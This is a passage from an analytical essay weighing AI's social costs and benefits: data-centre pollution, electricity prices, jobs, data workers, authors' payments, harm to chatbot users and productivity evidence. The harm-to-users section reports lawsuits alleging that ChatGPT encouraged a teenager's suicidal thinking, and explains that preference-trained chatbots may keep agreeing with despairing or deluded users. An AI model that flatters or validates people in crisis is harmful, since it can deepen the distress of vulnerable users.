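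Most data centres also keep diesel generators for power cuts and run them regularly for tests. Per unit of electricity, diesel generators emit 200 to 600 times as much nitrogen oxides as a new or well-controlled gas plant. Han and colleagues assumed that the generators at Virginia's data centres emit a tenth of what their permits allow, and estimated that these emissions cause 13 to 19 deaths and $220 million to $300 million of damage a year. That fraction is a guess, and the damage would be ten times as high if the generators emitted the full permitted amount.

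Muller's total also excludes chip factories. Han and colleagues estimated that one in Arizona causes $26 million to $39 million in health damage a year, and that the same factory in Ohio would cause $94 million to $156 million. Muller mentions water use and noise as sources of local conflict but puts no price on either.

### A disputed estimate in Northern Virginia

The Vantage VA2 data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, has run mainly on eight gas turbines since April 2024. It is next to homes, and neighbours had complained of constant noise before anyone estimated the effect of the exhaust, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers*. The council, a conservation group, commissioned Cork and Dominici's (2026) *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility*, which estimates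 that the site's permitted emissions would cause $53 million to $99 million of health damage a year, including 3.4 to 6.5 deaths.

Particle levels would rise most in Loudoun County, which gave the project its local approval. The average increase there would be 0.034 micrograms per cubic metre. But neighbouring Fairfax County has nearly three times as many people, so it would account for 38 per cent of the total exposure, compared with 17 per cent in Loudoun.

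The state regulator, Virginia DEQ, replied two months later. Its *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026) argues that the estimate overstates the damage at least tenfold. This is partly right, because Cork and Dominici assumed the maximum emissions the permit allows. In 2025 the site emitted 69 per cent of its limit for fine particles and 47 per cent for nitrogen oxides. Reducing the estimate to 69 per cent of its original value gives $37 million to $68 million.

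The rest of the tenfold reduction has weaker support. Virginia DEQ had once compared InMAP, the model behind Cork and Dominici's pollution maps, with the EPA's preferred method at a different power plant. InMAP's result was at least five times higher at the one location where a comparison was possible. But Cork and Dominici used COBRA for their dollar figures, and DEQ had no COBRA pollution levels to check. DEQ argues that COBRA's air model is even cruder, which is a reason to doubt COBRA's results but does not show that they are five times too high, or too high at all.

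The regulator also points out that particle levels at the Loudoun monitor fell from 8.2 micrograms in 2023 to 6.4 in 2024, the year the turbines started. But smoke from Canadian wildfires had raised the 2023 level, and changes that large would hide any increase of 0.03.

The more basic disagreement is over whether fine particles do harm where the air already meets the federal limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Cork and Dominici hold that no level is safe, and cite studies of more than 60 million older Americans that found harm below the limit. Virginia DEQ replies that the EPA considered this evidence and judged the benefits of a stricter limit too uncertain. But the EPA also said there was no "bright line" below which effects stop, and DEQ concedes that it has no expertise in health calculations. Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) answered that DEQ had examined compliance, while its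 own study examined health effects. The national totals from Muller and from Han and colleagues also depend on the assumption that small increases in fine particles cause deaths even where the air is fairly clean.

Whether on-site gas is worse for health than the grid depends on who is right in this dispute. The turbines could have generated at most about 0.8 TWh in 2025, so the reduced estimate implies roughly $45 to $85 of health damage per MWh, compared with Muller's $19 for the Virginia grid. If the regulator is right about the tenfold error, the figure is about $7 to $13, and the turbines do less harm per MWh than the grid. Vantage plans to shut the turbines down once it gets a grid connection.

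### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

In 2024 xAI began building its Colossus 1 data centre in South Memphis, next to historically Black neighbourhoods. Thermal images later showed that the company had been running more than 30 gas turbines there without permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

Researchers found little change in the air near xAI's data centre, according to *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, their article reprinted by the radio station AM 920 The Answer. They modelled how the exhaust spread, compared satellite readings from before and after the turbines started, and checked monitors in the Boxtown neighbourhood. Their findings are good evidence against a large local increase in particles, although the modelling relied on technical details from xAI. The findings are weaker evidence about total damage, because increases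 too small for a monitor to detect can still add up across a metropolitan area.

xAI has since put many more turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Mississippi Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reports that the number of temporary ones there rose from 18 to 46 in under a year. State regulators said that turbines on trailers need no permit for their first year, as Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* explains. The civil rights organisation NAACP disagrees and has sued, and Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that a judge has let the case proceed.

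The regulators have also approved 41 permanent turbines, which would emit nearly 20 tons of fine particles a year, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026). The law center commissioned a study led by Cork, which found that particle levels in some communities could rise by 0.5 micrograms, over three times the highest increase that Cork and Dominici found near Vantage. The NAACP cites an estimate of $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year. That is less than the original Vantage estimate despite the larger local increase, probably because far fewer people live downwind.

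Those figures cover only the permanent turbines. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supports the lawsuit, says the unpermitted ones could emit up to 180 tons of fine particles a year, nine times as much as the permanent plant. Actual emissions depend on how many turbines run and for how long.

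## Costs to people: electricity bills, jobs, data work and harm to users

Data centres can also raise other people's electricity bills. This cost is easier to measure than the harm from polluted air because it is already in dollars, but the whole increase is not necessarily a loss to society. Some of it pays for new power plants and lines, which use labour and materials that could have gone to something else. The rest may go to the owners of existing plants. Economists call that a transfer. It cancels out in a cost–benefit analysis because the owners gain what households lose, although the households still have less money. The distinction between a transfer and a loss to society also matters for jobs and payments to authors.

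### Electricity bills

Much of an electricity bill pays for lines and power plants that cost the same however much people use them. Suppose a local grid has $100 million in fixed costs and sells 1 TWh of electricity each year, so it has to charge 10 cents per kWh to cover those costs. Then a data centre buys another 0.25 TWh a year. If the grid has spare capacity, the charge falls to 8 cents, because customers share the same $100 million across more electricity. If the grid needs upgrades costing $50 million a year and everyone pays the same rate, the charge rises to 12 cents.

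The IEA said in its 2026 report that new demand can lower electricity prices where there is surplus supply and raise them where supply is tight. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that US states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price rises. But most of that growth came before the current data centre building boom.

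Data centres are also unusually hard for utilities to plan for. They are large and clustered together, and developers build them faster than utilities can build power plants. The IEA adds that operators often ask for bigger connections than they need at first and fill the buildings with servers gradually. A utility may therefore build for demand that comes late or never comes.

The best evidence of higher prices comes from PJM, which runs the largest regional grid in the United States, covering Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners offer capacity for a future year. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and pays every accepted plant roughly the price of the highest accepted offer. For example, if PJM needs 100,000 megawatts and the highest accepted offer is $50,000 per megawatt, the total is $5 billion. If data centres raise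 the need to 105,000 megawatts and the highest accepted offer to $80,000, the total rises to $8.4 billion. Of that $3.4 billion increase, $400 million pays for the additional capacity and $3 billion goes to plants that would have been available anyway.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that existing and forecast data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four capacity auctions, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). In the first seven months of 2026, data centres added $10.48 per MWh, or 9 per cent of the wholesale price. A household that uses 900 kWh a month would pay about $9 a month more if its utility passed the cost on evenly. The actual effect varies by state and utility, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026).

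The monitor's estimate leaves out any effect of data centres on transmission costs or on the price of electricity itself, so the full effect could be larger. But data centres are clearly not the only reason bills are rising. PJM's wholesale price rose by about $37 per MWh from the same months of 2025, and the capacity cost of data centres could account for at most 28 per cent of that. The estimate also compares what the auctions cost with what they would have cost without data centres. Removing the same amount of any other demand would have saved a similar sum, but data centres get the blame because theirs is the demand that is growing.

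Data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction, and Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of that $6.5 billion was for data centres not yet built. If developers cancel some of those projects, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

High prices have not yet attracted enough new power plants, which would eventually bring prices down. The same auction fell about 6,520 megawatts short of PJM's target for reserves, compared with about 210 megawatts in the auction before it, according to Utility Dive. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, blame constraints outside the market for slowing new supply. PJM expects its peak summer demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030.

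While supply cannot increase, a large part of the extra payment is a transfer from customers to plant owners, which the Kaldor–Hicks test does not count. Adding the whole $29.4 billion to pollution damage would therefore overstate the cost to society. The full amount would still be a fair measure of what customers lose, and regulators can shift some of that loss onto data centres with special tariffs.

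### Jobs

AI can reduce employment by doing tasks that people were paid to do. It can also increase employment by helping workers produce more at lower cost, which may attract more business. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that research cannot yet show which effect is larger, partly because few firms have used AI for long.

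The most detailed US evidence is about young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

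From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent.

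Employers mostly made these cuts by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that language models are good at written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, and worse at what people learn through years of practice.

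Roughly half of the 19 per cent gap comes from employment growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. Some of that growth may be people who would otherwise have taken an exposed job. If a graduate becomes a nursing assistant because no software company is hiring, employment is lower in the exposed occupations and higher in the less exposed ones, so the gap counts that graduate twice.

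Iscenko and Millet (2026) object that the slowdown started too early for AI to have caused it. Using the same definition of exposure, they found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. They argue that employment fell later because employers had already stopped replacing people who left. A hiring freeze in 2022 is a good explanation for the start of the decline, but a weaker one for a gap that was still widening in 2026. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors add that the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and when they allow for rising interest rates and remote work.

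Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when the comparison is limited to occupations with similar levels of education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of their paper, says that the data cannot show how much of the gap AI caused.

Evidence from France is similar. In October 2026 the Banque de France published *Generative AI*, in which economists at the bank and HEC Paris combined administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. They used a language model to rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent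 in the least exposed. The gap is much smaller among older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

The decline in France comes to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the exposed occupations. The labour market has become harder to enter, but this does not mean there are 75,000 fewer jobs. Employers had fewer places to fill because departures also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Firms that reported heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from others in their total number of employees.

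Statistics Canada was more sceptical. In November 2026 it found little evidence that AI is why young Canadians are finding it harder to get work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as it would in a weak economy. This suggests AI isn't to blame for the whole decline, though it could still explain a difference between exposed and unexposed jobs where one exists, as in France.

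Call centres are a useful case because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from a company that sells workforce data, puts global call centre employment 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to grow in step with other office work. Since ChatGPT appeared, they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

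The Philippines' outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth doesn't rule out a global decline in call-centre jobs, because the total also includes information technology and other office services. The decline also began in rich countries, and a US company that closes a call centre in Ohio and opens a smaller one in Manila reduces employment worldwide while increasing it in the Philippines. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that US companies are still moving work abroad.

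### What a lost job costs society

Suppose a company replaces a worker who earns $40,000 a year with software that does the job equally well and costs $10,000 a year to run. If the worker finds no other work that year, the worker loses $40,000 and the company gains $30,000. Society is $10,000 worse off, which is the cost of the software. The other $30,000 of the worker's loss is a transfer to the company.

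If the worker instead spends six months unemployed and then takes a job at $36,000 a year, they earn $18,000 that year and are $22,000 worse off. The company is still $30,000 better off, so society gains $8,000. The worker loses in both cases, but the loss to society depends almost entirely on what the worker does next. The calculation assumes that wages reflect what people produce, and it leaves out the distress of losing a job.

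Revelio's figures suggest that call centre workers who change jobs often move to worse ones. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who moved went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher.

Young people who are shut out of jobs by AI may earn less for years. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadian graduates who entered the job market in a typical recession earned about 9 per cent less at first and took around ten years to catch up. Whether young people shut out by AI will recover at the same speed is unknown, because jobs usually come back after a recession but those lost to AI may not.

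Economists could put these losses in dollars by multiplying the average lost earnings by the number of people affected, but no study has established how many people AI has kept out of work.

### Data workers

Developers pay people to rate a model's answers, write examples for it to learn from and label violent or sexual text so that software can filter it out. Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), an investigation for TIME, found that people in Kenya who labelled such text took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work. Workers read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, and one described recurring visions afterwards. Sama said its workers could take home up to $3.74 an hour and that it offered them counselling.

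Some data workers in rich countries are also poorly paid. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year, and a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. The sample was small, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so the survey is better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

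Low wages for data work are easy to measure but hard to classify as a cost to society, because a cost–benefit analysis treats a wage as a transfer from developer to worker. Doubling the wage would make workers better off and the developer worse off by the same amount. Workers agree to the pay, often because their other options are worse. The objection to low pay is that it divides the gains unfairly. Psychological injury is a cost to society because nobody gains from it. Applicants may not know how the work will affect them, so the wage may not compensate them for the risk, and their families and public health services bear some of the consequences.

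### Authors and other creators

Developers trained language models on books, articles and websites, mostly without asking or paying the authors. In the largest known payment so far, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

That sum reflects the legal risk Anthropic faced for downloading pirated books, rather than a price for training. Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the part of US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work someone wilfully copies, so Anthropic had a strong reason to settle regardless of how much the books had contributed to its models.

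Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had brought too little evidence. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works and so weaken the incentive to write. Alsup had rejected that concern, comparing it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competition for authors.

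The judges' disagreement is partly about economics. Training a model on a novel does not use the novel up, so paying its author is a transfer, not a cost to society. Society loses something only if authors who expect no payment write fewer or worse books, and that loss would be hard to estimate because nobody can observe the books that go unwritten. Another argument for paying authors is fairness, regardless of the effect on future books. Developers built a valuable product out of other people's work, and many of those people now compete with it.

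### Harm to users

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle a case brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died.

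A chatbot could plausibly do this kind of harm because developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. A model that agrees with a despairing or deluded user can make matters worse over hundreds of messages. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But a lawsuit contains one side's allegations about one person, so even a strong case cannot show how common such harm is.

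OpenAI published the best-known estimate of how often users show signs of a mental health crisis in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

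Those numbers count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. About 5 per cent of American adults reported serious suicidal thoughts in 2023, according to the US government's annual survey on drug use and health, so a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would hear from many suicidal people even if it never made anyone worse. The harm depends on how it replies. In test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI judged that 91 per cent of its updated model's replies met its standards, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. This does not mean that 9 per cent of the 1.2 million people would get replies that fell short, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI also set the standards and graded the replies.

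*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group and covered only people already using the app, so it has much the same weakness as the lawsuits.

Experiments give better evidence of benefit. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with mental health problems either to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, significantly more than in the waiting group. But the researchers had trained Therabot on dialogues written for therapy, and staff monitored its messages. The people who waited received no attention,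 which probably makes the chatbot look better than it would against ordinary care. The result shows what a carefully supervised chatbot can do, but it is weak evidence about general chatbots used without supervision.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to use ordinary ChatGPT for four weeks, with different combinations of text or voice and conversation topic. Participants who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. However, they chose how long to use it, so the reason may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

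The effect of chatbots on suicide would be simple to value in dollars if anyone knew how many deaths they caused or prevented. At the value of a statistical life that Muller used for air pollution, 100 additional suicides would count as a loss of more than $1 billion, and preventing 100 would count as a gain of the same size. The available evidence doesn't show whether chatbots increase or reduce suicides overall. To find out, researchers would need to compare suicide rates among similar people with and without access to a chatbot, and the study would have to be very large because suicide is rare.

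## How the benefits are measured

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them, so developers' sales are a poor measure of their value. Economists can instead ask users how much money they would accept to give up chatbots, or measure how much more people produce at work with a language model than without one. Neither method captures benefits such as scientific discoveries, which can help people who have never used a chatbot.

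### What users would want for giving up chatbots

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,908 American users. The researchers asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw only one sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

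Because the sums were assigned at random, the share of people who refuse a given sum shows how many users value a month of chatbots at more than that. If 55 per cent refuse $10 and 45 per cent refuse $20, then about 10 per cent of users value the month at between $10 and $20. Repeating this for the whole range of sums gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value. Anyone who gives up chatbots also stops paying for a subscription, so the result is consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it.

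The average was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in a similar survey in July 2025. To get a national total, Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied it by their estimate of the number of users aged 18 to 64:

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The total value for 2025 was $116 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that the total had risen to $183 billion by July 2026, based on a third survey. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the latest increase came from growth in the number of users. By comparison, consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on generative AI tools in 2025.

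In March 2026 half of users would have given up chatbots for a month for about $11.40, far less than the mean of $124.50. The median was up from $3.40 the year before (the paper also gives the earlier figure as $2.27). Only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of users, but it depends heavily on the highest valuations, which the survey measures least well. Twelve per cent of people refused even $500, and the calculation counts each of them as if $500 were their price. They contribute about $60 of the $124.50, and so roughly half of the $172 billion total. That total would be more than $80 billion higher if their true price averaged $1,000, and a lot lower if many of them were not taking the offer seriously.

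That possibility is part of a wider problem called hypothetical bias. People's survey answers often differ from what they do when the money is real, since they give up nothing by turning down an imaginary $200. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, but argue that the bias is probably similar in each survey, so the growth in value is more informative than its level. They add that the total could be too low, because people may forget the AI built into search engines and customer service, and someone who could manage without AI for a month might want more than twelve times the monthly payment to give it up for a year.

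Each respondent also considers giving up chatbots while everyone else keeps them, so the survey can overstate their value to the group as a whole. For example, a graduate might use a chatbot to polish job applications because all the other applicants do. If she alone gave it up, she might miss out on an interview, so she refuses $100 to do so. If all the applicants gave it up, each would have about the same chance of a job as before, but the survey total would still include at least $100 for each of them.

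Nobody knows how much of the $172 billion is of this kind. It is probably a minority, because 83 per cent of users look for information with chatbots, and a good answer about a tax form or a recipe is just as useful when other people have one too. But 54 per cent use them for writing and 49 per cent use them at work, where people are more likely to be competing.

### What trials found at work

When a language model helps someone at work, part of the benefit goes to their employer and customers, and a survey of users misses that part. Randomized trials can measure it for particular tasks. Researchers give the tool to randomly chosen workers and compare their output with that of workers without it, so that any difference comes from the tool. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas reviews the research up to March 2026 and judges that the evidence heavily favors productivity gains.

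In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, economists at MIT, ran one of the earliest trials, which is still among the most cited. They gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks such as press releases and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half took 40 per cent less time on average, and their work was 18 per cent higher in quality, according to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Imas also describes three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more changes to their code. However, their builds failed more often, so some of the extra output may have been trial and error.

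The benefit depends on the task and on who is doing it. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked 25 per cent faster with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities. On a task outside its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers. Among 640 small business owners in Kenya, a GPT-4 assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent and struggling ones did 8 to 10 per cent worse.

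The best-known negative result comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In 2025 it had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in software they knew well, and AI tools made them 19 per cent slower. (A table in the IEA's 2026 report mistakenly lists this result as 19 per cent faster.) The trial was small, and models can now complete much longer programming tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed today. A more durable finding is that the developers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time they save.

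A gain on one task is also smaller when spread over a whole job. If a developer spends 30 per cent of the week writing code and AI halves that time, it saves 15 per cent of the week, because the developer still has to attend meetings and wait for code reviews. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records. Many workers reported saving time, but two years after ChatGPT was launched, the effect on their earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent. The workers could still have produced more, with employers keeping the gains, or they could have used the time saved to make their days easier.

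### From tasks to the whole economy

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise US total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by only about 0.66 per cent over ten years. This measure suits a cost–benefit analysis better than output per hour, which also rises when companies buy more equipment.

Acemoglu's method starts from the fact that cheaper tasks matter in proportion to their size. If tasks that make up 1 per cent of the economy become 10 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1 per cent more with the same resources. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the numbers that each forecast multiplies together:

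| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| Product: productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most about three times Acemoglu's, but the inputs are multiplied together, so the differences compound. In an economy of $30 trillion, Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent is about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 per cent is about $2 trillion. Acemoglu's 27 per cent is the average of the 40 per cent time saving in Noy and Zhang's trial and a 14 per cent gain among customer support staff, so his forecast is based on what the models of 2023 and earlier could do.

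Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's own research institute, offer three scenarios in place of a single forecast. By MIT Stone Center's account, these raise total factor productivity by 0.7, 3.1 or 13.4 per cent over six years, to 2030. Even the lowest would slightly exceed Acemoglu's ten-year gain in six. (The highest has the economy growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think anything above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years.)

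US output per hour rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, compared with an average of 1.6 per cent over the past 20 years. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual growth rate of 3.6 per cent for the third quarter alone, but quarterly rates are volatile.

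Economists disagree about whether AI caused the recent improvement in productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the chatbot survey, argued in February 2026 that companies' investments in AI were starting to raise productivity, which he estimated had grown by 2.7 per cent in 2025. The official figure turned out to be 2.2 per cent. Imas also saw signs of AI's effect in the data that spring. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, disagrees. He found in July that total factor productivity had hardly changed, and that output per hour was rising because companies were using their existing factories, servers and hotel rooms more fully (Axios, 2026). Productivity is growing faster in industries that use a lot of AI, but it already was before the pandemic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026)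 judge that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread.

Companies' own reports fit the sceptical view for now. Wells describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which just under 70 per cent of firms used AI and 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity. Brynjolfsson argues that firms first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which produce nothing that statisticians count as output, and that the gains come later. Personal computers followed that pattern. But this theory predicts weak early figures whether or not the later gains arrive, so those figures can't test it.

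Acemoglu's forecast now looks low because it is based on weaker models than those of 2026, which can complete long programming tasks and help with scientific research. But it is still consistent with the national data, since a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year is far too small to see in figures that move by more than that every quarter. A gain of about 0.7 points a year, Aghion and Bunel's figure, should become visible in total factor productivity if it continues for several years, but no such gain was visible by mid-2026.

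These productivity gains overlap with the $172 billion of consumer surplus. A freelancer who finishes work an hour earlier thanks to a chatbot may demand more money to give up the chatbot for that reason, so adding the two figures would count the hour twice.

### Benefits that have no price

An earlier cancer diagnosis can be worth far more to a patient than the price of the scan, but neither productivity figures nor a survey of chatbot users would measure that value. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. According to Imas's summary, screening with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening, with no more false alarms and 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. These figures do not show how many women will live longer,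 because some of the extra cancers might have been just as treatable if doctors had found them later. The system analyses images and is not a language model, so the trial is not evidence of the benefits of chatbots.

Scientific results are even harder to value. In 2026 OpenAI used AI to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. Carollo and colleagues cite the result as an example of AI speeding up research. Anyone can use a mathematical result for free, so it adds very little to GDP, and no user would think of it when deciding whether to give up ChatGPT for $50.

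The $1 million prize doesn't measure the result's worth either. Engineers have used these equations to design aircraft and pipelines for generations without having the answer, so the immediate practical gain may be small. It can take decades for anyone to find a use for new mathematics, and occasionally the use is enormous. Mathematicians might also have solved the problem eventually without AI, in which case the benefit is having the answer sooner. A cost–benefit analysis that leaves out such results treats them as worth nothing, which is almost certainly wrong, but any particular figure would be a guess.

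### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that existing uses of AI could save 13.5 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That is about as much energy as Indonesia uses now, or 3 per cent of the world's consumption. It is also about 3,750 TWh, roughly four times the 950 TWh of electricity that the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. More than half the saving would come from industry. In Brazil, for example, steelmakers use an AI tool that predicts the temperature inside a blast furnace and helps them burn less fuel.

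The estimate describes what is possible, and the IEA does not expect it to happen by itself. Energy companies told the agency that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Many also lack usable data, and some worry about data protection. Many regulated utilities also earn a set return on the money they invest in equipment, so a power line can be more profitable for them than software that makes the line unnecessary.

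A more serious objection is that most of these savings don't need language models. The IEA says that many commercial products for saving energy still use older methods, such as statistical programs that learn when to turn a building's heating down. The specialised models used in science and industry are typically far smaller than the leading language models and use many orders of magnitude less energy. A government could in principle discourage the largest language models and still get most of the 13.5 exajoules of savings.

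The two overlap somewhat. Designs developed for language models have improved predictions of new materials' properties, and engineers increasingly use language models to search technical documents. That might justify crediting language models with a fraction of the savings, but nobody has estimated the fraction.

The IEA also calculates that if AI speeds up economic growth, the extra activity would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, about as much as AI could save. An assessment that counts both productivity gains and energy savings as benefits of AI therefore has to include the energy the extra growth would use.

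### The next best tool

The benefit of a tool is its advantage over whatever people would otherwise use. Suppose a shopkeeper needs to translate a contract. A translation from the largest language model is worth $50 to her, one from a small model $47, and one from the free software she used before $30. Language models as a whole are worth $20 to her, but the largest model adds only $3 over the small one. The $3 is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to train the largest model.

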